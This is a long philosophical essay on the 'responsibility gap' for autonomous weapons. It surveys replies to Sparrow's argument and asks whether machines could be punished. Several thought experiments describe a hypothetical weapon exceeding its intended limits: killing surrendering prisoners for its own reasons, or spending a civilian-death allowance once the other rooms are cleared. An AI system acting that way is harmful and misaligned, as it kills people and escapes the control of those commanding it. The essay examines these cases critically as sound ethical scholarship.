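Sparrow suggests that anti-personnel mines and weapons of mass destruction violate the same condition, because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who in particular dies. In a note he concedes that people do blame whoever used a weapon of mass destruction for all the deaths, because the user could expect them and there is no other plausible candidate for blame. He says both reasons may fail to apply to an autonomous weapon. But the only new candidate is the machine, which he treats as enough of an agent to take blame away from the officer, though he has argued that it cannot be responsible itself.

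### Two thresholds

The gap therefore exists only if people stop being responsible for what a weapon does before the machine itself becomes responsible. In 1943 the United States was already using a weapon near the bottom of the scale of autonomy, the Mark 24 "Fido" torpedo, which homed in on German submarines with microphones. *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons* (Fleming, 2025) gives it as an early example of a weapon that found its own targets. Nobody would say that the torpedo's homing excused the crew that released it. On Sparrow's view, the case for blaming people gets weaker as a weapon decides more for itself, until at some point the case fails.

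He gives a good reason to think that a machine's responsibility begins very late, since the machine would have to be able to suffer. He says much less about why the officer's responsibility should end early. Someone could agree with everything he writes about punishing machines and still think that people remain responsible for a weapon, however autonomous, until it becomes a person.

Champagne and Tonkens accepted that somebody must be responsible for everything done in a war, but stressed that the argument covers only a narrow range of machines, those sophisticated enough to make their own choices but unable to feel pain or pleasure. They held that every semi-autonomous or remotely controlled military robot then in existence fell outside this range, because people could always answer for how they had programmed or activated it. They also argued that building limits into a robot's behaviour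 avoids Sparrow's problem without solving it, because a robot that cannot break its rules is no longer the kind he was asking about.

This is fair as philosophy, but a defence ministry would be happy to avoid the problem. If limiting what a weapon may decide keeps people responsible for it, the argument gives states a reason to impose such limits, and a ban is only one way to do that.

### From "nobody answers" to "do not build"

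Sparrow concludes that deploying these weapons would be unethical, but does not say that nobody should build them. The conclusion about deployment holds only if the responsibility condition is strict, meaning that no benefit could outweigh it. Sparrow gives two arguments for the condition, and only the argument from respect makes it strict. Suppose an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as human soldiers would have killed in the same battle. If responsibility matters only because prosecutions reduce suffering, the weapon might still be the better choice. The argument from respect rules it out, because on that view killing fewer people does not make it acceptable to kill them as if they were vermin.

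A ban on building needs at least three further premises.

The first, which comes from Sparrow, is that states which own such weapons will end up using them in the forbidden way. The manager of Future Combat Systems assured him that a person would approve every decision to fire. He grants that this would avoid the problem for a while, but he doesn't expect it to last, because fighting is getting faster than human reactions and an enemy can jam the radio link to the operator. Once one country has weapons that work without supervision, every other country has a strong incentive to follow. He adds that a human with the final say may not help much if a computer has already selected what to show her as a threat. Events have moved in the direction he predicted. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister, telling the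 Guardian that "we strive for full autonomy", and according to Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026), the US military announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in April.

The second is that the weapons have no acceptable use that would justify having them. Sparrow does not argue for this, and his conclusion covers only decisions that might threaten human life. A machine that shot down incoming missiles or sank unmanned boats would not cause deaths that nobody could be held responsible for. A government might also want the weapons purely as a deterrent, just as some people defend owning nuclear weapons even if firing them would be wrong.

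The third is that a ban on building would work, and would not leave the countries that obeyed it vulnerable to those that did not. Sparrow (2009), in *Predators or Plowshares?*, acknowledges the difficulties. Preventing development would mean regulating research, and university work on robot football or search-and-rescue machines has obvious military uses. Two drones with the same engines and sensors can have completely different capabilities because of their software. Engineers can write and test that software in a simulation, where no inspector would see it, and then load it into existing aircraft. He takes this as a reason to start negotiating early, but sees only "a small chance" of success.

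The first and third premises are in tension. Stronger military pressure to remove people from decisions makes it less plausible that owning the weapons and using them responsibly will remain separate, which strengthens the case for never building them. But the same pressure makes governments less willing to sign a ban or keep to it. Other weapons treaties have faced this difficulty, and some have survived it. It therefore does not make a ban hopeless, but the responsibility argument does not help resolve it.

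When Sparrow himself called for limits on development in 2009, he relied mainly on the danger that robotic weapons would make wars more likely, including accidental wars. He mentioned responsibility but set it aside for lack of space. That year he also helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics. In its *Mission Statement* (2009), ICRAC asked governments to discuss prohibiting the "development, deployment and use" of armed autonomous systems, and did not mention responsibility. Alongside it, ICRAC publishes a statement adopted by majority vote at an experts' workshop in Berlin in 2010. That statement called for a ban on further development, and also said that wherever somebody must decide to use force, at least one human being must be personally responsible and legally accountable for the decision and its foreseeable consequences.

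In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) based the case for a ban on a different argument, that sending a machine to kill people expresses contempt for their humanity, whoever is responsible. He admitted that this argument depends partly on social convention, as the rules on treating corpses do, and that it is a weaker foundation than critics of the weapons might like. But it avoids the question of whether the machine is an agent, which had become awkward for the trilemma.

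### What kind of machine the argument needs

Simpson and Müller point out that the two original papers describe different gaps. Matthias's gap arises when a machine adapts to its surroundings and its makers can no longer fully predict its behavior. Sparrow's gap requires something closer to a mind, an agent that acts for reasons but is not competent enough to be responsible. Both gaps cover far fewer machines than the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The radar-hunting Harpy meets that definition, but it does not learn in flight or have reasons of its own.

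Target-recognition software now commonly uses neural networks. Developers typically train a network on many labelled examples before the weapon goes into service, and it then stays fixed until they update it. Such a weapon only partly fits Matthias's description of a responsibility gap. Nobody can read the network's rules, but its makers can test the same version that the army will use and estimate how often it fails. Matthias would answer that an average failure rate cannot predict the next case with certainty. The same is true of artillery shells, and nobody thinks that their scatter leaves a responsibility gap. The estimate is less useful if the battlefield looks different from the test data, since the error rate may then be much higher than the measured one. A weapon that kept learning during its missions would fit Matthias's description fully.

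Such software is even further from the machine in Sparrow's example. A network that labels a shape as a tank does not assess whether guarding prisoners is worth the effort. If it attacked surrendering soldiers, it would probably have failed to recognise the surrender, which is the kind of error Sparrow excluded. In 2016 he accepted that his argument probably depends on a "richer and more demanding" idea of autonomy than the ordinary one, and that some planned weapons would have no agency. Yet in the same paper he gave weapons governed by machine learning as perhaps the clearest case of a system whose behaviour people will struggle to explain without talking about its "reasons". That difficulty does not make the system an agent, and only an agent's choice could relieve the officer of blame in the way the trilemma requires.

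In a note to his 2007 paper, Sparrow hints at a machine that might come closer to making a decision of its own. He says the aircraft need not literally think about revenge or fear. It might only weigh factors that its designers gave it, such as preserving friendly forces and damaging enemy morale, and conclude that killing the prisoners is the best plan. A weapon that was given a broad objective and worked out how to achieve it could go wrong in this way without misidentifying anyone. Whether that would count as its own decision, or only as the result of a badly specified objective for which its designers should answer, depends on the answer to the earlier question about "could".

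Learned target recognition does make attacks harder to explain, and explanation is half of accountability. An article in Responsible Statecraft argues that the laws of war assume an attacker can give the facts that led them to believe a target was military, whereas a deep-learning system produces a score or a classification without any reasoning that people can read. The *Vincennes* tapes exposed the crew's mistakes, but a recording from a drone might show only that its software rated an ambulance as 94 per cent likely to be a military truck, and perhaps nobody could explain why.

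Even so, the drone would not have chosen to attack an ambulance in Sparrow's sense. The officer who launched it could not plead that the decision was the machine's, but she could say that she had no way of knowing it would make that mistake. That is an ordinary excuse, and whether it is a good one depends on what the tests had shown and what she had a duty to find out.

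## Replies that place responsibility on people, 2009 to 2026

Most philosophers who reject Sparrow's argument look for responsibility in what people knew and did before a weapon was launched. An officer who says she could not have known that her weapon would attack an ambulance, for example, is making a claim about her own knowledge and conduct. The Uehiro Centre's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017) concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places artificial intelligence after long-range artillery, strategic bombing and precision weapons in a series of technologies that each put more distance between the people who use force and the people who suffer it. The chapter denies that artificial intelligence fundamentally changes the moral structure of war. Someone who accepts this still has to decide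 which people are responsible, and for what.

### What a commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that the commander is responsible. For the sake of argument, he grants that a responsibility gap would be a serious problem and that people are responsible only for what they control. He then argues that a commander does control something important. On his definition, she controls an outcome if there is an order she could give for which two things are true:

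- If she gave the order, the outcome would occur, both in the actual situation and in all relevantly similar ones.
- If she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of those situations.

He calls this "robust tracking control", because the outcome tracks the order. Loading a mission description into a machine counts as giving an order.

Suppose a commander orders a reliable autonomous weapon to bomb a particular compound at a set time. The weapon will destroy the compound if and only if she gives the order, so she controls whether it is destroyed. Now suppose she sends the weapon to patrol a large region, out of radio contact, and attack legitimate targets. It bombs a convoy. If the trucks had been a few miles further on, the weapon might have followed the same order and attacked something else, or nothing. She therefore does not control whether it bombs that convoy.

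Himmelreich says she does control a broader outcome, in which the weapon goes on patrol and bombs either some target or none. He calls this a probabilistic outcome, and the attack on the convoy a particular outcome. The possible worlds in which the weapon bombs this convoy are a subset of those in which it goes on patrol and bombs something or nothing. Her order ensures that the actual world is one of the larger set but does not determine which one. On his view she is responsible for imposing a risk but not, strictly speaking, for the attack on the convoy.

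Himmelreich argues that a person can be responsible for a death without controlling who dies. In his example, a killer has two people at his mercy and uses a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but he is obviously responsible. A commander is also not excused just because the result was the opposite of what she wanted. If the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger both die, he has to answer for taking the risk. Himmelreich thinks the same reasoning covers Sparrow's example of an aircraft that kills prisoners for reasons of its own, since a commander can foresee that a weapon might pursue the wrong aims as well as misidentify targets.

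The example of the random killer is of limited help because the result is murder whichever person the machine kills, whereas a patrol may end in a lawful attack or no attack. Judging the commander requires knowing how likely a wrongful attack was and what she hoped to gain. Because the broader outcome includes the possibility that the weapon bombs nothing, controlling that outcome amounts to little more than controlling whether to launch, and Sparrow never denied that the commander controls the launch.

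If launching was reasonable, there may be nothing to blame the commander for. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, points out that taking a risk that turns out badly is not in itself a fault. She may have had a good justification, or she may have been blamelessly ignorant of something crucial. Himmelreich would not object. He says that control is at most part of what makes someone responsible, and that a commander can be answerable, with a duty to explain herself and perhaps to apologise, without being blameworthy. He has a good case that she always owes an explanation, but it does not follow that anybody could fairly punish her.

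The commander's responsibility depends largely on what she could have foreseen. Himmelreich thinks this condition is easy to meet, because everyone knows that mistakes happen, and armies test their weapons and tell commanders how often they fail. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares her to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car during the seizure, but he knew the risk and chose to drive, so the chapter holds him responsible. It allows that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

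That exception might be large. The driver has some idea of how often his seizures come. A commander who knows only that mistakes happen cannot tell whether her weapon will pick the wrong target once in ten thousand attacks or once in ten, and she may learn little from tests on a desert range about how often it will err in a port city. But if nobody can give her even a rough error rate for the port, launching there is probably reckless, and she would then be at fault.

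Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, supports the case for blaming commanders with the example of a crime by human soldiers. During a deployment to Iraq that began in 2005, Private Steven Green and three other soldiers left their post and raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl. Green also shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. The Army had enlisted him on a "moral waiver" because of his criminal record. Before the murders he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill, and on a screening form he had listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis". Schieman argues that the leaders who kept him on duty were morally at fault, and that their blame is more or less independent of Green's. In the same way, a commander who fields a weapon despite good evidence that it cannot tell civilians from soldiers is to blame whether or not the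 weapon is any kind of agent.

Green's case is a good answer to the idea that a machine's choice would excuse the officer, because Green's choice was fully his own and still did not excuse his superiors. But the comparison is persuasive partly because the warnings were so plain, and a weapon that had passed its tests would not give any. Schieman expects more sophisticated weapons to demand more foresight and competence from commanders. He is less afraid that nobody will be accountable than that many people will share the blame for what machines do on their behalf.

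### Accepting the blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens offer a solution for cases in which the commander has done nothing wrong. They accept all three parts of Sparrow's trilemma, but they think a high-ranking person, such as a president or a general, could publicly agree beforehand to take the blame for whatever the weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. The person gets the prestige of the office and any praise for what the weapons do, and in exchange accepts punishment for the weapons' crimes. Champagne and Tonkens compare this role to that of a ship's captain, who takes the blame for what the officers do even when nobody can trace their actions to the captain.

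A signature would establish who would be held responsible before anyone died, and it would give the signatory a strong reason to insist on tests and refuse doubtful missions. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign. They think a unanimous refusal might be enough to halt development, since there would be little point in building weapons that nobody would take responsibility for.

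Kiener argues that the arrangement cannot make blame fair. To blame someone is to judge that they did wrong without justification or excuse. A signatory who did so is to blame whether or not she signed anything, and her signature cannot make her blameworthy if she did not, just as nobody becomes hateful by declaring that they deserve hatred. Courts can punish people for strict liability offences without proof of fault, but Kiener points out that most such offences are minor, carry little stigma and put the burden of a dangerous activity on those who profit from it. Killing surrendering soldiers is a very serious crime, and a general does not profit from the weapon as a factory owner profits from a factory.

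He also doubts that the signatory's consent gives her enough control. If signing is a condition of the job, her only chance to refuse comes before she knows what the weapons will do. If she can decide later, she may not sign, and the responsibility gap remains. The second point is weak, because Champagne and Tonkens would not let anyone launch a weapon without a signature.

Champagne and Tonkens replied in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (2023), which sorts the ways of finding a culprit by who chooses the person and when. A community that picks somebody after the harm is scapegoating, and one that picks an unwilling person beforehand is framing them. Somebody who volunteers afterwards is a martyr. They argue that only willing acceptance beforehand is just. The signatory is connected to the deaths because the machine could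 not have run without her agreement, and she knew that nobody could predict what it would do. But this makes the signature less important than it was in the original proposal. If switching on an unpredictable weapon is reckless, she is at fault for switching it on, and a court could blame her for that without any signed promise.

Kiener thinks that people can use a promise-like declaration to take on a more modest duty to explain the harm, apologise for it and try to prevent a repetition. They can do this even after the harm has happened, provided they took part in developing or using the system. He argues that victims have an interest in somebody owing them these things, because otherwise the death is treated as an insurance matter. A bereaved family might value this a great deal, but it involves no punishment.

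Whether the blank check deters anyone depends on whether the signatory expects to be punished. Champagne and Tonkens admit that governments and courts hold powerful people to account less often than others. A president who signed for ten thousand strikes could be almost certain that at least one would go wrong, and nearly as certain that she would not go to prison for it. If prison were a real prospect, the people readiest to sign might be those who had thought least about the danger. Research described by Adam Mickiewicz University criticises philosophers for paying too little attention to how armies assign responsibility in practice and to the incentives of commanders. An officer whose promotion depends on completing missions may sign whatever lets the mission go ahead.

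Champagne and Tonkens also consider the danger that signatories would be too cautious and leave life-saving machines in storage. They answer that less autonomous machines might provide most of the benefits. For weapons, the most useful consequence of the proposal is that a signatory who feared punishment would want a weapon whose behaviour she could predict, in a place where she knew who was likely to be present.

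A narrower promise would avoid Kiener's main objection. The form could state that the signatory has read the test results and checked that they apply to the terrain and traffic of the mission. If she signed without checking, she would have failed in a duty of her own, and it would be fair to blame her for that. But the form would merely record her name if she lacked the test results, enough time to read them or the authority to stop the launch.

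### Who carries the risk

Simpson and Müller think Sparrow asks the wrong question. Engineers build bridges to a required standard of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call a tolerance level, rather than to withstand everything. If a bridge falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and if it falls because a lorry was over the posted weight limit, the driver is to blame. But if the cause is a once-in-300-years flood, and a stronger bridge would have been a waste of money, people may have died without anyone being to blame.

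Simpson and Müller apply the same scheme to autonomous weapons. Public authorities must set the tolerance level, engineers must meet it, and commanders must keep to the conditions it assumes. Anyone who fails in these duties is to blame for the resulting deaths. Some deaths will remain that the standard did not require anyone to prevent. Nobody is to blame for these, which Simpson and Müller call a blameworthiness gap. Somebody may still owe compensation for them, as a drug company may when a useful medicine harms one patient in a thousand.

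This is acceptable only if it is fair to impose the risk on civilians, who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller do not think a lower death toll is enough, because whoever imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another reduces expected deaths to 11 but raises the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000, five times what it was. The second policy saves more lives but uses a minority to protect everyone else.

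The risk that autonomous weapons pose to civilians in war should be compared with the risk that soldiers would pose. Simpson and Müller therefore require that a force that includes autonomous weapons put enemy civilians at less risk of wrongful death than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows.

Suppose an army is about to take a town of 10,000 civilians. If it sends only soldiers, it expects to lose 60 of them and kill 20 civilians by mistake. If it sends autonomous weapons, it expects to lose 5 soldiers and kill 40 civilians. Total deaths fall from 80 to 45, but each civilian's risk doubles, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250. The weapons would be the better choice if only total deaths mattered, but Simpson and Müller's conditions would forbid them because the army would be protecting its soldiers at the expense of people who had no say.

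If better software cuts the expected civilian deaths to 15, the soldiers still gain far more than the civilians, but everyone is safer than before, so the weapons meet the first condition. They fail the second if the manufacturer has a version that would kill only 10 civilians.

Weapons that lower the average risk to civilians can still raise the risk to some of them. Suppose that 500 of the townspeople are farmers who drive pick-up trucks, and that the software sometimes mistakes a loaded pick-up for one carrying a machine gun. With soldiers, 1 farmer and 19 other civilians would die. With the weapons, 6 farmers and 9 others would. The civilian total is still 15, but the farmers' risk has risen from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 83. Nobody could justify that to the farmers on the ground that their neighbours are safer. By the reasoning Simpson and Müller took from Lenman, the weapons should have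 to reduce the risk for every identifiable group, which is a much stricter test than reducing the average. The difference matters for one of their own examples, in which weapons patrol parts of Syria and attack pick-ups with heavy guns mounted on the back.

The comparison also assumes that the soldiers would have attacked anyway. A government unwilling to lose 60 soldiers might have left the town alone, and the civilians' risk without the weapons would then have been close to zero. Simpson and Müller accept that making it too easy to go to war is a serious objection to such weapons, and they do not claim to have shown that the weapons are acceptable all things considered. Their slogan is "Regulate; don't ban," and they are most confident about places with few civilians, such as the air, the deep sea and nearly empty land.

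Sparrow could reply that even if risk is distributed fairly, a widow still does not know who decided to kill her husband. Simpson and Müller answer that which killings count as disrespectful depends largely on convention. People no longer think that artillery insults its victims, and Simpson and Müller expect robots to become just as familiar. They may be right, but people can get used to things that are wrong, so familiarity alone does not show that killing by robot is acceptable. Their better point is that somebody did decide how much risk the husband would face. The widow can ask the officials who set the tolerance level to defend it.

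### Responsibility across an organisation

Sparrow's list of three candidates for responsibility looks incomplete once officials and engineers are considered. *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (Schulzke, 2013) describes the military hierarchy as a system for dividing responsibility among people who make decisions at different levels. If an autonomous weapon operates within that system, its creators and its civilian and military superiors can share responsibility for what it does. Kiener reports Schulzke as arguing that commanders are to blame if they send a weapon into combat with badly written rules of engagement, fail to make sure it is safe to use, or use it in an unjust war.

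When several people share responsibility, each answers for their own fault, as the people disciplined over Kunduz did. Dividing responsibility therefore cannot help when nobody was at fault. It can also make each person's share look too small to punish, as the many causes of the Tornado's loss did.

A bolder idea is that an organisation can be responsible even when none of its members is. The armed forces and the arms industry may be agents, since they set goals, gather information and act on it. Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, examines whether this kind of group agency could fill the responsibility gap for autonomous weapons. A loose network of ministries and contractors may not be organised enough to count as an agent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit suggest that people may hold such a group responsible anyway. Taylor accepts this only where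 it would push the group to develop the agency it lacks. Parents similarly hold a small child responsible in order to teach it.

The Patriot shootdowns suggest how a group could be at fault. Perhaps everyone who dealt with the crews' narrow training and the unreliable transponders did the job they had been given, but nobody had the job of checking whether the whole system was safe for friendly aircraft. One could reasonably say that the organisation should have checked, but also that some senior officer should have given somebody that job, which would again put the blame on an individual.

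Punishing an organisation is harder than blaming it. Champagne and Tonkens note that fining a company works only because people lose money. If a court fined a defence ministry, the money would come from taxpayers, most of whom had nothing to do with the strike. The fine might still lead the ministry to change its procedures, and the money could go to the victims, but the fine would not give a culprit what he deserved.

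In a later article, Taylor concluded that collective responsibility is of limited use. Some models of it do not fit the use of artificial intelligence, and others fit but provide a kind of responsibility that does not remove the problems that make people worry about a gap. In *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, Wood (2024) thought that armies seldom need such models, since a human will nearly always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. He is surely right about the decision, but he goes too far in including everything that follows, for the same reason that Himmelreich's commander is not to blame for every bad result of a reasonable risk.

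### Fewer deaths and no culprit

These replies would be unnecessary if saving lives mattered more than having somebody to blame. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since 2009 that autonomous weapons could obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Simpson and Müller summarize his position as allowing armies to use the weapons so long as fewer people die than would in fighting between humans. A machine does not fear death, so it can wait for better information when a soldier would shoot first, and it does not get drunk or want revenge. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) likewise holds that there are strong moral reasons to develop such weapons, even leaving aside cost and military advantage, and that any argument for a ban has to outweigh them.

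Arkin wanted to keep humans responsible. Champagne and Tonkens describe his proposal for a "responsibility advisor", software that would show a commander before a mission which choices were hers and what she would be responsible for. He also proposed giving the machine a numerical stand-in for guilt, which would trigger a reprimand above a threshold.

The older cases give Arkin some support. A machine working from the same data as the sailor on the *Vincennes* would not have mistaken a climb for a descent, and only a human being could have committed Private Green's crimes. The Patriot cases count against him because the software was wrong. Simpson and Müller call it a deep and difficult question whether machines or soldiers will put civilians at greater risk, and they cite the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who takes the opposite view to Arkin. Bellaby (2021) doubts that greater machine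 autonomy would help, because an artificial intelligence that could really reflect on its decisions would be unpredictable and dangerous in a weapon.

Average error rates also don't show how errors are distributed. A thousand drones with the same software can all make the same mistake on the same morning, before anyone has noticed it, whereas two tired gun crews usually make different mistakes. An army that measured only the average over a long war might miss the danger of a very large number of errors in a single day.

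If Arkin is right, though, autonomous weapons might kill 10 civilians in a campaign where soldiers would kill 20. People who reject the weapons because no one could be held responsible would then have to accept ten more deaths. They would be asking a woman in the war zone to face twice the risk so that, if soldiers killed her, a prosecutor could in theory bring a case. Such cases are rare, so she would probably prefer the machines. Sparrow argues from respect that being killed with no one to answer for it is a special wrong, but it is not obvious why avoiding that wrong should matter more to her than halving her chance of being killed.

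This conclusion is weakened because an army seldom has to choose between fully autonomous weapons and unaided soldiers. It could use the same sensors and software to warn a human operator that the target is on a no-strike list, and get much of the safety while keeping the operator. Where the fighting leaves time for that, the army doesn't have to accept that nobody can be held responsible.

Accountability also helps test Arkin's claim that the weapons kill fewer civilians. Testing it depends on investigators who identify the dead and check whether each strike was lawful. If no officer has to answer for a wrongful strike, nobody in the army has much reason to look for one, and an army that does not look will report few or none. So even someone who cares only about the number of deaths has a reason to want a person to be responsible for each strike.

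### Gaps that people already accept

The last reply is that there may sometimes be nobody to blame, but that this is not a disaster. Himmelreich, who writes about responsibility gaps, has similar doubts about them. He defines a gap as a case in which something that can act but cannot be responsible does harm, nobody is responsible for the harm, and a person who did the same thing would be. Harm done by animals fits this definition, as he notes in a footnote, but nobody thinks the moral order has broken down when a bear kills a hiker.

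Simpson and Müller also cite the murder of James Bulger, a British toddler whom two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed in 1993. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. Children that age are capable of terrible things, but no society keeps them all under constant guard to avoid such gaps in responsibility.

Champagne and Tonkens think machines differ from tsunamis, whose ethics nobody debates, because people build machines and could choose not to switch them on. This is a fair reply to the comparisons with the bear and with Bulger's killers, since nobody raised the killers to be weapons. But people also choose to build bridges and sell medicines, and they accept that some of the resulting deaths will be nobody's fault.

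*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that prevention and respect for victims do not always require punishment, so a responsibility gap need not be a moral tragedy, though it may sometimes matter. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the whole debate repeats older disputes about responsibility, especially over the importance of reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. People who think resentment needs a proper target will find a gap hard to accept, while those who see blame mainly as a tool for improving behaviour will ask whether another tool would work.

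People who want somebody to blame may not wait to find out who is responsible. In 2018 a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Champagne and Tonkens report that prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, who had been streaming a television show behind the wheel, with negligent homicide. Vasquez may well have deserved the charge, but the nearest human is easy to blame even when others made the important mistakes. A soldier supervising a weapon could be blamed in the same way while being much less at fault. Tolerating a responsibility gap is sometimes the only way to avoid an injustice to that soldier.

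A responsibility gap is easiest to tolerate when it covers a few deaths that occur despite everyone taking proper care, somebody investigates, and the families receive compensation. It is much harder to tolerate if an army can create it at will. A minister who bought an autonomous weapon because nobody would be blamed for its mistakes would have found a way to kill people without consequences. The minister's choice is then the wrong that someone should answer for, and exposing it requires the kind of investigation that the gap was supposed to make pointless.

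The replies therefore dispute different premises of Sparrow's argument, and none depends on rejecting the fourth, that nobody can hold the machine responsible.

| Reply | Premise it denies | What it puts in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders control the risk | 3: it is unjust to hold the commanding officer responsible | She must answer for the decision to launch |
| Blank check | 5: there is no other candidate | A senior person who agreed beforehand to take the blame |
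| Fair distribution of risk | 3 and 5, and premise 1 if it requires somebody to blame for every death | Regulators, engineers and commanders who meet a strict standard |
| Shared or group responsibility | 2, 3 and 5 | Everyone with a share of the fault, or the organisation itself |
| Better compliance with the law | 1, read as a rule that no benefit can outweigh | Fewer wrongful deaths |
| Tolerable gaps | 1: a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death | Prevention, investigation and compensation |

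## Whether the machine itself could be punished

These critics all look for a person or an organisation to hold responsible for what a weapon does. A few philosophers have instead disputed a claim in Sparrow's trilemma that most of his critics accept, that nobody can hold the machine itself responsible.

### Why Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering

Sparrow argues that holding someone morally responsible means treating them as an appropriate target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. If nobody can imagine what punishing a machine would involve, then the machine cannot be responsible. He considers several possible punishments. An army that paid its robots could dock their wages for minor offences. It could also lock a robot up, confine it through its programming, damage it, or send shocks through the electrodes with which it senses damage in combat. For a war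 crime, the army could destroy the robot.

These measures might satisfy a desire for revenge, but Sparrow doubts that any of them is punishment, because punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that people take seriously. A victim's relative who asked whether the robot had suffered enough would not be satisfied to hear that its gears lacked oil or that it had been unable to go online to play chess. Sparrow's test is how people would feel if they learned afterwards that another aircraft had dropped the bomb. They would think they had seriously wronged the first aircraft and owed it something in return if they had really punished it, but would only have wasted an aircraft if it felt nothing. On this view, switching off a dangerous drone is like grounding a faulty airliner, and rewriting its software is a repair.

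To be punishable, a weapon would need moral understanding as well as the capacity to suffer. A dog can suffer, but a court martial could not punish it. Sparrow's reason for not punishing child soldiers is that they cannot connect the penalty with the crime, and the same reason would apply to a weapon that could suffer but lacked moral understanding.

Sparrow assumes, with little argument, that the most plausible theories of punishment include the suffering condition. That is reasonable if punishment is about giving wrongdoers what they deserve. But if its purpose is to prevent crimes, suffering matters only because it works on human beings, and something else might work on a machine.

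### Deterrence without pain

*Punishing Robots* develops that idea. The paper accepts what Sparrow says about programmers and commanders, but argues that an army could achieve three of the four usual aims of punishment with a machine that feels nothing. The army could incapacitate a robot by switching it off or destroying it. It could rehabilitate the robot by reprogramming or retraining it, or scrap it if nobody could correct what it had learned. Deterrence is harder, because it works on people through the prospect of pain, shame or loss. The paper argues that any useful weapon pursues a goal, so a commander can deter it by ensuring that wrongdoing hinders that goal.

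Suppose a commander orders a robot to clear a house of armed opponents "without killing any unarmed humans". If the robot understands the order, it has no reason to kill an unarmed person, because doing so would mean failing. The paper calls this prevention. If the order allows up to three such deaths, the robot can kill unarmed people but has a reason to avoid it, because each death uses up part of the allowance and leaves it fewer options later. The paper counts this as deterrence.

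In another version, the robot's goal is to have a human reviewer declare its mission a success, and its calculations include a 90 per cent probability that the reviewer will declare a failure if any unarmed person dies. If *p* is its chance of clearing the house without killing an unarmed person, and *q* is its chance if it is willing to kill one, then killing gives it a 0.1*q* chance of being declared successful. It therefore kills only if *p* is less than 0.1*q*. If *p* is 30 per cent, it will never kill an unarmed person, because 0.1*q* cannot exceed 10 per cent. If *p* is 5 per cent and *q* is 100 per cent, it will kill one, because 0.1*q* is then 10 per cent.

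These incentives can fail in ways that a soldier's fear of prison would not. In the paper's example, a house has four rooms with three civilians in each. A robot with an allowance of three deaths clears the first three rooms without killing any civilians, then throws grenades into the last one because it still has its whole allowance. The 90 per cent penalty has a similar flaw. It is the same for ten deaths as for one, so after the first killing the robot has no further reason to hold back. A supervisor who can change the orders during the mission, as the paper recommends, would help with both problems, and so would a penalty that rose with each death.

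The more carefully someone designs the incentives, though, the easier it is to find a person to hold responsible. An officer chose the allowance of three. The law of war forbids attacks aimed at civilians who are taking no part in the fighting, so the officer could not lawfully allow the robot any deliberate killings of them. The paper says in a footnote that the people who drafted a robot's rules of engagement would be to blame for disproportionate attacks. That is a good answer to Sparrow, but it denies that the humans escape responsibility, a point the paper had set out to concede.

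The paper gives up the aim of retribution. It argues that this loss matters little because states often abandon retribution for the sake of peace, as the Allies did when they gave the Japanese emperor Hirohito immunity after the Second World War. But the Allies got something in return, so the example shows only that other things can outweigh retribution, not that it has hardly any value.

### Machines that respond to blame

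*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (2023), an essay in the online AI magazine *The Gradient*, goes further and argues that a robot could deserve blame. It describes future robots with "machine guilt", an internal state that records that an action was wrong and how seriously, then changes how the robot values similar actions. This state would serve the same function as human guilt without feeling unpleasant. Engineers might train such a robot on battlefield recordings and simulations in which people had scored possible actions by how right they were. If its commander later blamed it for killing prisoners, the robot would acknowledge the fault and revise its values.

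According to the essay, a wrongdoer deserves blame if blame can serve its purpose, which is to mark an act as wrong and get the wrongdoer to admit this. A robot that had done wrong and could admit it would therefore deserve blame. The essay concedes that treatment that does no harm is not strictly punishment, so it uses "punishment*" for destroying or disabling a robot in a way that expresses condemnation of what it did. Punishment* would teach the robot, deter other robots designed to learn from its example, help to restore trust, and show the enemy that their lives mattered. The essay argues that giving up the pleasure of hurting the offender is no moral loss.

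The essay also explains why a strict safety standard would not be enough for a machine that really chooses what to do. Suppose an army trains a battalion so well that it poses less risk to civilians than any earlier one, and one of its soldiers then commits a war crime. Nobody would say that the battalion's good record settles whether that soldier deserves punishment, and the essay argues that the same holds for the machine. Simpson and Müller could reply that they were discussing weapons that make no such choices, and the essay agrees that their standard is sufficient for those.

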